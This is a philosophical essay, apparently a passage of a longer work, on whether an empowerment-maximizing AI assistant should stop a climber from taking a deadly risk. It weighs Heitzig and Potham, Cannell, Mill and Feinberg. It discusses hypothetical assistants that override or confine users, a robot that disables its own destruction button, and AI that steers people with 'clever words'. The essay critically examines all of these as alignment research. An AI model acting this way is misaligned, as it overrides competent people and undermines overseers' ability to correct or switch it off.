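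Heitzig and Potham work through a similar case in their 2025 supplement. A robot can give a person a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds one goal she can attain, but taking it ends her ability to attain any others. If she could attain about 100 goals without the pill and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot gives it to her only if the chance that she takes it at any given step is below about one in a million. The limit is lower still if the pill might not work as she intends. If the robot instead maximized a plain sum of bits, the limit would be about one in 46,000. Because the limit in Heitzig and Potham's formula falls with the square of the number of goals she can attain, the robot is less willing to give the pill to someone who can attain many goals than to someone who can attain few.

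All of these results require the model to continue after a death. When ρ = 1, Heitzig and Potham can compute the total penalty one step at a time. The total at any state is that step's penalty plus γ times the expected total at the next state, and a final state has no next state to add. Every further step therefore makes the total worse, however good the step is. One of their axioms has the same consequence, since it requires that a final state in which everyone has unlimited power leaves the score unchanged. Ending the model therefore counts the same as everyone having unlimited power from then on.

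If the model stops at a person's last living moment, the robot has a reason to bring that moment forward. Without discounting, forty yearly steps at 10 bits add up to a penalty of 40/1,024, while a single step adds only 1/1,024, so the shorter life scores better. Adding a final step for death, with a penalty of 1, only partly solves the problem, because the robot then benefits from delaying death only if each step of life carries a penalty smaller than 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, this protects people with more than 6.6 bits, but the robot would score higher if an injured woman with 5 bits died sooner. With γ at 0.9999, the limit rises to 13.3 bits, and even the healthy climber falls below it.

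The remedy is to model death as a state with zero power that keeps incurring a penalty of 1 at every step. Heitzig and Potham do this in their examples, where a coma leads only to more coma and a destroyed robot stays destroyed. But their general framework assumes a finite model with final states and no loops, so a designer working within it has to add dead steps until every future ends at the same time, though the axioms do not require this. Martin, Everitt and Hutter found the same problem for agents whose rewards lie between −1 and 0, and Heitzig and Potham's penalty, treated as a negative reward, stays in that range whenever power is not below zero.

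In the 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person's power can be negative. If four outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, she has −2 bits of power and a penalty of 4 per step, while someone in a coma has 0 bits and a penalty of 1. A robot that followed the formula literally would choose a coma over such a life. The 2026 version avoids this by always counting a person as having attained at least one goal that the present state fulfills, which keeps every score at zero or above.

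### The dispute over a cutoff

Critics of empowerment as a goal for AI systems argue that no cutoff is safe, because a short one makes the assistant neglect its user's future and a long one makes it want her to save money and never spend it. A fixed date also makes the assistant behave oddly as the date approaches. An assistant whose cutoff is December 31 would accept about twice as much risk in July as in January, and in late November it would ignore a death on the last day of the expedition. The critics think that a cutoff would have to adapt to the situation, and that nobody has an easy way to build one.

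Defenders reply that empowerment should govern only the long term. More money, health and knowledge make almost any goal easier to reach, so an assistant that builds these up will, over many years, serve nearly any wish its user forms. It is easier to learn what she would enjoy this evening than what she will want in thirty years, so they would use a separate model of her preferences for short-term choices.

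Defenders add that much apparent spending converts one kind of empowerment into another. A dinner with friends turns money into friendship, and an expedition uses up savings but leaves behind skills, companions and a story to tell. If the trip left the climber with just a tenth of a bit more empowerment, or about 7% more outcomes, for the remaining forty years, it would add another 4 bit-years and raise the break-even risk from 0.05% to about 1%. The answer then depends mostly on how the assistant's model values the years after the climb, and a model that represents avalanches in detail but friendship poorly will undervalue them. Defenders concede that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is real spending, which a purely long-term assistant would discourage.

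Critics and defenders also disagree about Du and colleagues' simulated moon landing, in which an assistant shares the controls with a human pilot. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground. Critics take this as proof that more empowerment is not always better. Defenders blame the game's short horizon. They argue that a real craft would run out of fuel and crash, while a pilot who landed would have years of exploring ahead, so an assistant that planned further ahead would land.

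A longer horizon makes the assistant let the pilot land, because landing leads to more options later. It also makes the assistant keep the climber at home, because reaching the summit may not lead to more options and her death would remove all of them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a lower bound on a person's average reward, but the bound holds only for a discount factor close enough to 1, so it doesn't cover a short horizon. A designer who shortens the horizon so that people can take risks therefore gives up the main argument that raising their empowerment serves their goals.

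Some defenders expect the horizon to lengthen on its own. Discounting partly reflects doubt about whether a plan will work out, and an AI system that foresees more has less reason to doubt. People who live much longer would also care more about distant years. These changes would make confinement more likely if the assistant's discount rate fell faster than people's death rates. For example, if medicine cut both of the climber's death rates to a tenth, to 0.1% when free and 0.02% when confined, the assistant would choose confinement only if its discount rate were below 0.1%.

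### Matching the person's own discount rate

One proposed compromise is to give the assistant the same discount rate as its user, so that it gives up long-term options for present ones about as readily as she would. If the climber discounts her future at 5% a year, the assistant values freedom at 167 and confinement at 115, and leaves the door open. Supporters warn against setting the rate too high, because that weakens the argument that empowerment serves whatever she may later want.

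Matching the AI's discount rate to each person's own can lead it to confine patient people, though few people who plan for old age intend to give up their freedom for it. A woman who saves carefully, exercises and discounts her future at only 0.5% would be confined, because confinement scores 857 and freedom scores 667. Her reckless neighbor would be left free.

The assistant also has to find out her discount rate, which it can't reliably infer from the risks she takes. Suppose the climber accepts a 1% risk of death for the expedition's 0.19 bit-years. If she cared only about bits, this would mean she valued her whole future at 19 bit-years. With 10 bits and an annual death rate of 1%, the formula E/(d + h) then gives a discount rate of about 51% a year. But she may care a great deal about her old age and also love the mountain, which the measure doesn't count. An assistant that adopted the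 51% figure would let her climb, but it would also give almost no weight to whether she had a pension.

Economists also point out that a patient person may look impatient to someone with better foresight, because later consequences are usually harder to foresee than immediate ones. An assistant with better foresight that copied her apparent discount rate would be treating her uncertainty as a preference. It could instead tell her what it foresees and then watch what she chooses, which would give a better estimate of her discount rate and might change her choice.

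Heitzig and Potham's main formula applies a single discount factor to everyone. In an appendix, they describe an alternative that doesn't require observing a person's choices. It first adds up each person's power over her lifetime, with a separate weight on her future that could depend on her life expectancy. Someone with five years to live would then have more freedom to take risks than someone with fifty.

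This variant can count the same deaths twice. If the assistant's model already includes a death rate of 20% a year, her future at 10 bits is worth 50 bit-years, and the break-even risk for the expedition is about 0.4%. Adding a 20% discount rate because she will probably die within five years halves the value of her future to 25 bit-years and doubles the break-even risk to about 0.8%. To count life expectancy only once, a designer has to include it in either the model's probabilities or the discount rate, but not both.

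## The case for protecting life first

Defenders of an assistant that keeps the climber's car from starting argue that she has to be alive to get anything she wants, so protecting her life also protects her ability to pursue everything else she might value. Some roboticists add that a machine can follow the principle of protecting life first without understanding what people mean by harm. Some philosophers also argue that people often choose badly by their own standards and would reach more of their goals if someone stopped them.

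### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots obey three laws. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Salge and Polani argued in 2017 that robots could not follow sentences like these, partly because even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. Language models have since become much better at interpreting instructions, but "harm" is still just as ambiguous.

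"Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics" replaces each of Asimov's laws with a quantity that a robot can calculate and try to increase. The first law becomes the person's empowerment. The second becomes her influence over what the robot senses, and increasing this influence keeps the robot within her reach and makes its reactions predictable. The third becomes the robot's own empowerment.

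In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot. When she is close to the beam, her empowerment is highest if the robot stands in it, because she can then walk past. The robot therefore blocks the beam, although nobody has told it that lasers are dangerous or that she wants to cross. It also avoids crowding her, since its body would get in her way and lower her empowerment. When it is far from her, its position does not affect her empowerment.

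The robot in this example protects the person by giving her more options. Refusing to start the climber's car takes an option away, so the laser example has little bearing on the climber's case. Salge and Polani give a closer example, in which a robot can prevent the destruction of every robot on earth by giving one person a scratch. Asimov's first law forbids the scratch. They suggest that a robot that looked far enough ahead would accept it, because without robots people would suffer many worse injuries later. Such a robot would slightly harm a person for the sake of future empowerment, without needing her consent.

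Salge and Polani compare long-term protection with laws, such as environmental policies, that restrict what people may do now to limit later damage. They use the comparison to explain what a robot with a short horizon misses, and do not recommend that robots restrict people in the same way. The comparison also fits the climber badly, because environmental laws mainly protect other people and citizens can vote out the legislators who pass them.

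In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), a press release about the proposal, Salge said that a robot would try to keep a person alive and uninjured in a dangerous situation. He added that people do not want to be "oppressively protected by robots to minimize any chance of harm" and would prefer robots that maintain their empowerment. He seems to have expected the empowerment measure to rule out oppressive protection, since locking someone in removes most of her options.

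He is right about a robot with a short horizon, since over a single weekend a ban reduces the climber's empowerment far more than the danger does. But an assistant that adds up her empowerment over a very long future can still choose confinement. Salge and Polani also cite the psychologist Martin Seligman's argument that people suffer mentally when their actions seem to make no difference. That is a good reason not to confine anyone, but empowerment measures only what a person can bring about, so the climber's suffering doesn't lower her score unless it also reduces what she can do.

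### Survival as a means to nearly every goal

Jacob Cannell's online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) is the most ambitious defense of the protective view. It relies on instrumental convergence, AI researchers' term for the idea that plans for reaching almost any long-term goal begin with the same steps, such as staying healthy and earning money. An AI system that helps with these steps does not need an accurate model of a person's values, so Cannell concludes that "it simply needs to empower us." Survival comes before the other steps because death makes them impossible.

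He also states the idea mathematically. Let V(w) be the value a person places on a state of the world w, P(w) her power in that state, and β the discount factor per time step. Cannell claims that for many possible versions of V, the plan that maximizes

Σ βᵗ P(wₜ)

comes closer and closer to the plan that maximizes

Σ βᵗ V(wₜ)

as β approaches 1. If he is right, an assistant that protects a patient person's life is pursuing her own long-term goals for her, even when she objects.

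Two limits of this defense appear in Cannell's own writing. He acknowledges that the two plans do not converge for someone who wants to die, so the claim cannot show that an assistant would serve such a person by keeping her alive. He also describes the helper as following a golden rule, under which it treats a person as it would want to be treated if it were that person and either selfish or "sufficiently long-termist." Because of the last condition, the assistant does what a more patient version of the climber would want, but the actual climber may care more about this summit than about living into her eighties.

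One reader objected that people often accept less freedom in exchange for safety, such as fences beside stairs, restrictions on dangerous drugs and electrical sockets that cover live wires. Cannell replied that these measures increase empowerment, because death and disability take away far more of it than a fence does. He added that a person can gain empowerment by binding herself in advance not to use an addictive drug, since addiction would take away much of her control.

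The reader then asked how an AI system could recognize the value of a fence without a model of human irrationality. Cannell answered with the example of a child who doesn't understand what the fence is for. Cannell said the AI should calculate the child's empowerment using the AI's own, better understanding of stairs, which would lead it to put up the fence.

The argument works for the child because the child is wrong about a fact. It would also justify stopping a climber who had misread the avalanche forecast. If she has read the forecast correctly and agrees with the AI about the odds, the AI's better understanding of mountains gives it no reason to overrule her. They disagree only about how much the climb is worth, which empowerment doesn't measure. The addictive drug is a different case because the person who restricts herself in advance has consented.

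### When a robot should hand over something dangerous

Heitzig and Potham suggest that their robot would give someone the means to harm herself only if she most probably won't use them that way. Their reasoning is that having the means raises her power for a while, but using them might end it for good. They expect the robot to be even less willing to provide the means to harm others, because its objective gives extra weight to inequality between people.

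Their rule is close to what a careful friend would do, lending things freely and refusing only when there are signs of danger. But the formula can be much stricter than "most probably" suggests. The limit for the pill that causes a permanent coma was about one in a million at each step. A person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the pill will most probably not take it, but the robot would still refuse her.

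The robot's requests for confirmation offer some reassurance because they give the person time to change her mind before something irreversible happens. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to obey in the end, since she cannot attain her goals if it never carries out her orders. By their formula, it would ask twice if she gave the wrong order three times in ten.

Asking a person again helps only if their mistakes are independent. Someone who slips at random one time in ten will give the same wrong answer twice in a row only one time in a hundred. But someone whose judgment depression has distorted for months may give the same answer every time, so asking again the same afternoon will not reveal the problem.

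The confirmation formula also assumes that the robot ignores everything after the present step. A robot that counted later years would weigh her death against the one goal she attains by dying. With the settings in the pill example, it would refuse however often she confirmed. Heitzig and Potham's expectation that the robot eventually obeys therefore doesn't extend to fatal choices.

### Someone who has lived long enough

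JenniferRM, a commenter on Cannell's essay, asked what his AI would do if she decided to stop living after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and wanted to mark her death with a ceremony and some art. The usual reasons for intervening are absent from her example, because she is not in a crisis, has plenty of experience, and has had centuries to think.

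Cannell conceded that an AI that cared only about a person's empowerment would never want that person to give up on life. He suggested that the AI might by then have given the person so much power that its wishes no longer mattered. Alternatively, it might be working for humanity as a whole, and could accept some suicides because they would hardly lower humanity's total empowerment.

The second suggestion is weaker than it looks. If the AI adds up everyone's bits, the death of a person with 10 bits lowers the total by 10, whether the population is a hundred or ten billion. The loss is a smaller share of a larger total, but the share doesn't affect the choices of an AI that maximizes the total. It would let her die only if preventing her death reduced her and everyone else's bits by more than 10 in total, for example by using up resources that other people needed.

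JenniferRM rejected the first suggestion because she would have to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want. Designers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or switch them off, as a safeguard in case they were given the wrong goal. Needing that safeguard here would show that the goal was wrong. She added that the problem extends beyond death, since the AI would object to anything that left her with less than maximum empowerment. By that reasoning, it would also resist her giving away her savings or retiring early.

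Cannell answered that she would have nothing to negotiate, because an AI that aims to empower her also aims to give her power over itself, and might even hand over all its computing resources. But an assistant that adds up future empowerment also predicts how she will use the power it gives her. If it expects her to end her life with that power, it has a reason to withhold it, just as Heitzig and Potham's robot disables the button that would destroy it.

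As an alternative, JenniferRM proposed an AI that suggests ways to empower people and asks whether they want them, like Clippy, the animated paper clip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office. It would do nothing to a person without permission.

Stephen Zhao, another commenter, gave up a planned research project on human empowerment partly because of this problem. He objected that people sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision and accept its consequences, even when it leaves them with less power. His examples were tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean, environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree in protest, and people who want to die. He also pointed to the copilot that hovered instead of landing. The worst outcome he described was a person who wants to die, cannot, and feels steadily worse.

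Cannell explained the submarine trip by saying that tourists exchange money for knowledge and a story that strengthens their friendships. The protesters are harder for him to explain. A woman who ties herself to a tree for a day can do almost nothing that day. If she saves the tree, an assistant that looks a year ahead will notice the difference, but the empowerment measure counts it as only one more yes-or-no outcome. The measure also leaves out her reason for giving up the option of leaving, which is to make others take her seriously. Heitzig and Potham's measure could give her some credit, because it accounts for how other people are likely to respond.

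Zhao considered an assistant that switches between raising a person's empowerment and helping her reach a specific goal, with a separate part of the system to detect when she has committed to one. He doubted that this would work. The assistant would also have to infer what she wants, and the main appeal of empowerment was that it avoided this task.

### Cannell's four arguments about suicide

Besides defending his proposal against the objection, Cannell counted the prevention of suicide as evidence that empowerment is the right goal, because he was fairly confident that an AI fully aligned with human values would prevent it too. By full alignment he meant something like coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and had grown closer together. He gave four arguments.

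Cannell imagines a man, Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a benign tumor that makes him suicidal. Before the accident, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent it. Cannell holds that the earlier Bob's desire to live outweighs the later Bob's desire to die, no matter when the accident happened. He adds that the later Bob would probably accept a cure, and that most suicidal people would choose to end their suffering without dying if they could and believed it would work.

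This is a good argument for treating Bob, and for keeping him safe until doctors can do so. Giving priority to his earlier wish is harder to defend. Suppose the cosmic ray instead strikes a man who has wanted to die for years and leaves him glad to be alive. If earlier wishes always won, an aligned AI would have to side with his former wish to die, which almost nobody would accept. The important fact about Bob is that a tumor produced his later wish without giving him any new reason for it. JenniferRM's traveler has no tumor, and her wish developed over 500 years of experience. Cannell's claim also depends on a treatment being available, so it doesn't settle the case of a person whose suffering no treatment relieves.

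Cannell then considers every possible version of Bob. The suicidal versions rank the worlds they live in low, and the others rank theirs high. He argues that an AI system can satisfy all of them by preventing the accident and, more generally, suicidal states of mind, which would make worlds with a happy Bob more common and worlds with a suicidal Bob rarer.

Before the accident, this is a reason to prevent illness, and few people would object. After it, making the suicidal Bob rarer means changing the mind of a man who already exists. That is treatment if he agrees, but if he doesn't, the AI is removing the wish it was supposed to take into account. One of the essay's critics anticipated this, writing that an AI maximizing the power of someone who wants to die would have to either convince him that life is worth living or stop him from affecting the world. Cannell expects that his AI might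 use "clever words" to steer people towards greater empowerment, and he thinks such changes would probably be good for them.

The argument is also too broad, because it applies to any wish that most of a person's possible selves lack. If most possible versions of the climber prefer to stay at home, an AI could make the mountaineering version rarer on the same grounds. The argument would therefore justify overriding a settled choice as readily as a wish that is a symptom of illness.

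Cannell expects better foresight to make people more patient. Greater patience would then move their goals closer to empowerment, which is incompatible with suicide.

Patience makes the future count for more, whether it is good or bad. Suppose someone rates each remaining year at −1, where 0 is no better or worse than being dead, and has a death rate of 1% a year. By the discounting formula, her future is worth about −17 at a discount rate of 5% and −100 with no discounting, so patience gives her more reason to want it to end. But if a treatment might restore decades of good life, patience gives her a strong reason to wait and try it. The argument from patience therefore supports offering treatment and time. It supports overriding a settled choice only if the future can never be worth less than zero. Empowerment scores have this assumption built in because they never fall below zero.

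Most people are not suicidal and prefer that others not be. Cannell argues that when an AI simulates many futures and looks for agreement among them, even weak preferences of this sort will prevail, partly because most surviving future selves are not suicidal.

Counting only the survivors biases the result, just as surveying only the climbers who came home would make a route look safe. Other people's preferences also cannot show that someone is mistaken about her own life. An AI that acted on them would be enforcing the majority's wishes, which by Dworkin's definition is paternalism only if done for her own good. The same reasoning would let many mildly worried people keep the climber at home. Not everyone shares the preference Cannell relies on, either. Another reader replied to him that several countries allow euthanasia.

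Of the four arguments, this one would most clearly justify overriding a settled choice, because it doesn't depend on how the person reached her decision. The accident argument mainly supports treating illness, and the argument from patience also supports it if we allow that the future can be bad as well as good.

None of the four directly addresses a person who has decided, without illness or pressure, that a shorter life would be better. In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, J. David Velleman states two principles that would support her. The first is that a person has the right to shorten her life if doing so is a necessary means to, or consequence of, making it better on the whole. The second is that others should presume she is the best judge of her own good. Velleman has no settled position on assisted suicide. Because the first principle includes consequences, it would also cover the climber,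 if climbing makes her life better but probably shorter.

### Errors in reasoning

Cannell's defense relies on goals that people share. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that people are bad at reaching the goals they already have, so the government would often serve those goals better by preventing people from acting on their decisions. A review by the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organization, lists the errors she relies on. People look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, give too little weight to later consequences and are too optimistic about the risks they face. They therefore smoke, overeat, run up credit-card debt and fail to save for retirement.

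In her view, more information usually doesn't correct these errors, and neither do nudges. Gerald Dworkin's review of *Against Autonomy* contrasts her position with that of the lawyer Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who would enroll employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, and put healthy food at eye level in school cafeterias. Conly would use state power to make some choices impossible or very difficult. Her candidates for restriction include cigarettes, trans fats and very large restaurant portions.

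Conly presents this as paternalism about means. The government stops people from choosing a bad way of getting what they want, but doesn't tell them what to want. Her argument would apply to the climber if the climber believed that the route killed one person in 2,000 when it actually killed one in 200, and would stay home if she knew the true odds. Telling her the odds might not be enough, because people often assume that a risk they hear about applies to someone else.

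Conly also sees no reason to give one group power over others, since everyone shares these weaknesses, and she wants a democratically elected government to make the rules. An assistant that disables one woman's car on the basis of a private calculation does not meet that condition. If its makers claimed that it reasons better than people do, they would be rejecting the premise of her case for democratic control. The people who choose its horizon and discount rate are also as prone to error as its users.

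Critics reply that paternalism about means cannot stay neutral about ends, because people have conflicting goals. A smoker may want both good health and the pleasure of smoking, and a ban imposes someone else's weighting of these goals on her, even though she holds both. The same holds for a climber who wants both the summit and a long old age. If she knows the odds and still puts the summit first, she has made no error about means to correct. Conly's argument is much stronger for a smoker who has tried for years to quit, because a ban would then enforce the smoker's own ranking.

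## The case for a person's right to choose danger

Defenders of the climber's right to go believe nobody else has the authority to overrule her, even if staying home would be better for her. The classic source is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may compel an adult, by law or by the pressure of public opinion, only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good, "either physical or moral," does not justify compulsion.

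Under Mill's harm principle, society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Mill thought other people may still reason with her, plead with her and give her advice she doesn't want, as long as she makes the final decision. An assistant that followed him could warn a climber about avalanches several times, but would then have to drive her to the mountain if she still wanted to go.

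Dworkin's example of the damaged bridge comes from *On Liberty*, where Mill says passers-by may seize the man if they know the bridge is unsafe and have no time to warn him. If there is only a danger, others may warn him but not stop him, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people too delirious, excited or absorbed to think. A route that kills one climber in 200 is a danger in this sense. An empowerment-maximizing assistant that counts forty years of a climber's future empowerment would stop her at a tenth of that risk. Mill gives no figure at which a danger becomes large enough for others to decide.

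### Mill's two reasons

Mill treated utility as the final test of every ethical question, so he could not simply claim that people have a right to be left alone and had to explain why freedom leaves them better off.

One reason to let people choose danger is that they usually judge their own interests best. They care more about their own lives than anyone else does, and even the most ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than an outsider can. Outsiders must rely on general presumptions, which may be false or, even when true, misapplied. Mill thought that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly."

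Mill argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances better than others do, but he was writing about neighbors and legislators. An assistant that had read a climber's messages for ten years might predict better than she could how she would feel after giving up the mountains. Conly's evidence about errors in reasoning also weakens the claim that people judge well. Mill's argument still counts against an assistant that maximizes only empowerment, because such an assistant is built on the general presumption that more options are better, and its objective doesn't include her feelings.

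Mill's other reason is that choosing for oneself is part of a good life. He wrote that if a person has some common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode." Joel Feinberg's *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983) presents part of this reasoning as a "moral muscles" argument. It holds that the highest human good is to develop abilities such as judgment, feeling and moral preference. Like muscles, these abilities grow only with use, which means constantly making choices, including foolish ones, so interference stunts them. The argument would apply even to a perfect forecaster, because a person who always followed its orders would get no practice in choosing.

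Neither reason rules out every intervention. Cancelling one expedition would hardly damage the climber's judgment, while a fatal avalanche would end her development. Feinberg concedes that Mill showed only that overriding a person's choice always does some harm, not that it always does more harm than it prevents.

Mill also exempted children from his principle and, notoriously, whole societies he considered backward, for which he accepted despotism. His test was whether people can improve through conviction and persuasion, and an adult who can do so does not lose the ability when a cleverer adviser arrives. The test therefore doesn't support the argument a designer might make that a sufficiently capable AI system stands to adults as adults stand to children. But Mill's willingness to exempt whole societies shows how easily someone with power can misapply the test.

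### Ruling one's life and having options

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, Feinberg avoids the weakness in Mill's argument by making autonomy a right that doesn't depend on its benefits. He compares an adult to a sovereign state. Peru has the authority to govern its territory even if a neighbor would govern it better, and an adult has the same authority over her own life.

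Feinberg separates this authority from what he calls de facto freedom, the supply of options that a person's circumstances leave open. An option is open if nothing outside her prevents her from taking it or forces her to take it. The amount of this freedom she has depends on how many options are open and on their "fecundity," roughly how many further options they lead to. Empowerment with a long horizon measures something very similar. Feinberg considers this freedom valuable, but only as one good among many, which a person may trade for contentment, adventure or a cause she believes in.

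Feinberg gives the example of a man whom rescuers drag, kicking and struggling, out of a police state and into a liberal democracy. The man gains many options. Feinberg says the rescuers may even be right that this is good for him in the long run, but that they have still violated his autonomy. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would have no reason to object to the rescue.

Feinberg also considers techniques of behavior control, which can add or remove options, with or without a person's consent. The table compares his judgments with the effect on the person's empowerment. The second row assumes that the consent is voluntary and informed.

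| Change in options | Consent | Feinberg's judgment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Yes | No violation | Rises |
| Fewer | Yes | Others must not interfere | Falls |
| Fewer | No | Violation | Falls |
| More | No | Violation | Rises |

The empowerment score and the judgments differ when a person willingly gives up options and when someone forces options on her. Suppose a woman wants to enter a convent, and her vows of poverty and obedience would reduce her empowerment from 10 bits to 5 for the next forty years. Without discounting, she would lose 200 bit-years, so an assistant that added up her empowerment would resist her vows as strongly as it would resist a 50% chance of her immediate death. Feinberg would let her enter if she chose freely.

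The assistant's defenders might answer that it restricts her choices now to protect her choices later. Feinberg rejects this defense. He lists "future open options" alongside health and wealth as goods that do not justify overruling a competent adult. If nobody let him give up later liberties for a present benefit, he writes, he might have as much liberty as possible over his lifetime, but he would have lost the authority to decide how to spread it over his life. He does think parents should keep as many of a small child's important options open as they can until the child is old enough to choose among them. An empowerment-maximizing assistant does the same for adults but never hands over the choice.

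In his account, sovereignty is also all or nothing. One foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, as does a squadron of jets over its capital, although the jets are a more serious matter. Heidi Malm (2005) explains that, for paternalism, this means it doesn't matter how large the harm is or how gentle the coercion that would prevent it. No finite weight on autonomy in an assistant's objective could express such a rule, because enough bits of empowerment would outweigh it. A designer would have to write the rule as a limit on what the assistant may do.

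The rule is awkward for small things such as seat belts. Feinberg advises anyone who wants to allow seat-belt laws not to call them minor violations. It would make more sense to limit the protected territory to decisions that shape a life, such as whom to marry or what work to do. Climbing could fall inside or outside that territory. It probably falls inside for someone who has arranged her job and friendships around the mountains, but probably not for a tourist who booked a guided ascent last week.

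Feinberg admits that he cannot prove that people have this sovereignty. He asks readers to imagine being the person who is overruled. If she was wrong about a fact, she would be glad to hear the truth. If the disagreement is about which risks are reasonable given her values, she would resent having someone else's values imposed on her. Even if she later regrets the choice, she may not regret that nobody forcibly prevented it. This appeal works well for the climber but less well for a smoker who wishes that someone had taken her cigarettes away, since she might prefer to have been overruled.

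### What a count of options leaves out

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect is what a person is able to achieve among the things she has reason to value. The process aspect is how the outcome comes about, including whether she decides for herself without interference. Empowerment measures only part of the opportunity aspect, because it counts outcomes whether or not she values them.

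Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed what such a count assumes. They imposed three conditions on any ranking of sets of options by the freedom they offer:

- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options together offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- If two sets both gain an option that neither had, the ranking between them stays the same.

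Together these conditions allow only one ranking, by number of options. With four options a, b, c and d, the sets {a} and {c} offer equal freedom because each has one option. Adding b to both preserves the tie, so {a, b} ties with {c, b}. In the same way, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {d, c}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, although the two sets have nothing in common. Repeating these steps shows that all sets of the same size tie, and the second condition then ranks every larger set above every smaller one.

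When chance plays no part, empowerment ranks a person's situations in the same order as a simple count of possible outcomes, so it makes the same assumptions. One is that a woman who can only spend a pleasant evening at home has as much freedom as a woman who can only die, and empowerment gives both 0 bits. Another is that someone who can already travel by blue car gains as much freedom from the option of a red car as from the option of a train, though the train is more different. Empowerment can avoid the second result if the assistant's model treats the two car journeys as one outcome, but then the designer has decided which differences matter.

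Pattanaik and Xu called the counting rule naive but the conditions plausible, so anyone who rejects the rule has to say which condition is wrong. For the climber, the first seems the easiest to give up. She is better off if her only option is something she loves than if it is something she dreads, and many people would say she is also freer.

A better ranking would still leave out the process aspect. Matthew Ryan (2012), in his lecture slides *Freedom*, points out that such rankings take the set of options as given and so ignore "negative freedoms," meaning freedom from interference by others. A landslide that closes the road to the mountain and an assistant that disables the car lower the climber's score by the same amount. The assistant could even decide which weekends are open to her without changing her score, because if it banned the climb and arranged a choice between two concerts to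 replace it, she would still have 1,024 possible weekends, as before.

*Autonomy and Options* offers some support for treating an assistant's interference like a natural obstacle, such as a landslide. It argues that interference by other people, as opposed to natural obstacles, matters less to the value of a person's options than most writers claim. Even if this is right, it doesn't answer Feinberg's complaint that the assistant made a decision that belonged to the climber, whatever her remaining options are worth.

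### The dignity of risk

Feinberg's right belongs to people capable of deciding, so it gives less protection to those whose abilities others doubt. Disability advocates developed a separate argument for them. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the standard term of the time, Robert Perske (1972) argued that people with intellectual disabilities should have their fair and prudent share of ordinary risks. Perske, who ran an association for disabled children in Omaha, had seen reforms in Sweden and Denmark that he wanted Americans to try. In Sweden in the 1960s, Bengt Nirje had brought together people with and without intellectual disabilities to plan outings. The members without disabilities had instructions not to interfere with the others' decisions, even mistaken ones.

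Perske thought that removing normal risks damages people's sense of dignity, holds back their development and lowers them in the eyes of others. His article ends with the warning he is still best known for, that "there can be a dehumanising indignity in safety."

The phrase "dignity of risk" has since spread through disability services and elder care. In *Dignity of Risk*, James Meadours and Bill Gaventa call the right to be in risky situations a foundation of person-centered planning, which organizes support around what the person wants. A frail woman who lives alone may fall, but she may also love her apartment. A young man with a developmental disability may choke on his food, but meals may be the best part of his day. Clinicians who accept the dignity of risk ask how much danger is acceptable so that she can stay in her apartment or he can enjoy his meals, instead of assuming that no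 danger is acceptable.

An empowerment-maximizing assistant could recognize some of these benefits. If someone learns to ride the bus by getting lost a few times, she can reach more places for years afterwards, and an assistant that plans far ahead and models learning well would let her try. It would have more trouble justifying the young man's meals. If its model records only whether he has eaten, solid food has no advantage over a puree by that measure, and any risk of choking is a reason to forbid solid food.

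Perske's argument is less absolute than Feinberg's, because Perske wanted each person's risks to suit their abilities. Somebody has to judge which risks are suitable, and that person can be overcautious, but the argument requires them to consider what people lose by being protected.

### Slavery and death

Mill made an exception that seems to favor the assistant. He agreed that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave, because the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free." A person's voluntary choice is normally evidence that what he chooses is good for him, or at least bearable. But someone who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

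Feinberg reads Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery as an appeal to the slave's own long-run good, especially his future freedom, which makes it a paternalistic reason. Mill also comes closest here to arguing for maximizing empowerment. Death, too, ends all later use of a person's liberty, so defenders of a protective assistant could argue that Mill's reasoning extends to it.

Extending Mill's argument about slavery to the climber has several problems. Mill worried that the slave would remain in a condition that nobody could any longer presume he accepted, but a dead person doesn't remain in any condition against her will. Mill was also defending a refusal to enforce a contract, which stops nobody from living as another person's servant while both are willing, whereas disabling a car stops the climber. Finally, the climber is using her liberty when she sets out, not giving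 it up, and 199 in 200 climbers survive to use it again. Mill's remarks about the bridge leave dangers of that kind to the person who faces them.

Feinberg goes further and rejects the exception. He argues that a rational adult could have good reasons for giving away everything he owns, ending his life or even selling himself into slavery, and that the choice is his to make if it is voluntary. He compares the would-be slave to a country. If Canada's parliament voted to join the United States and other powers prevented the union by threats, they would violate Canada's sovereignty even though they preserved its independence. He also imagines someone who agrees to become a slave in exchange for ten million dollars for medical research, and asks whether this is any stranger than risking one's life to climb mountains.

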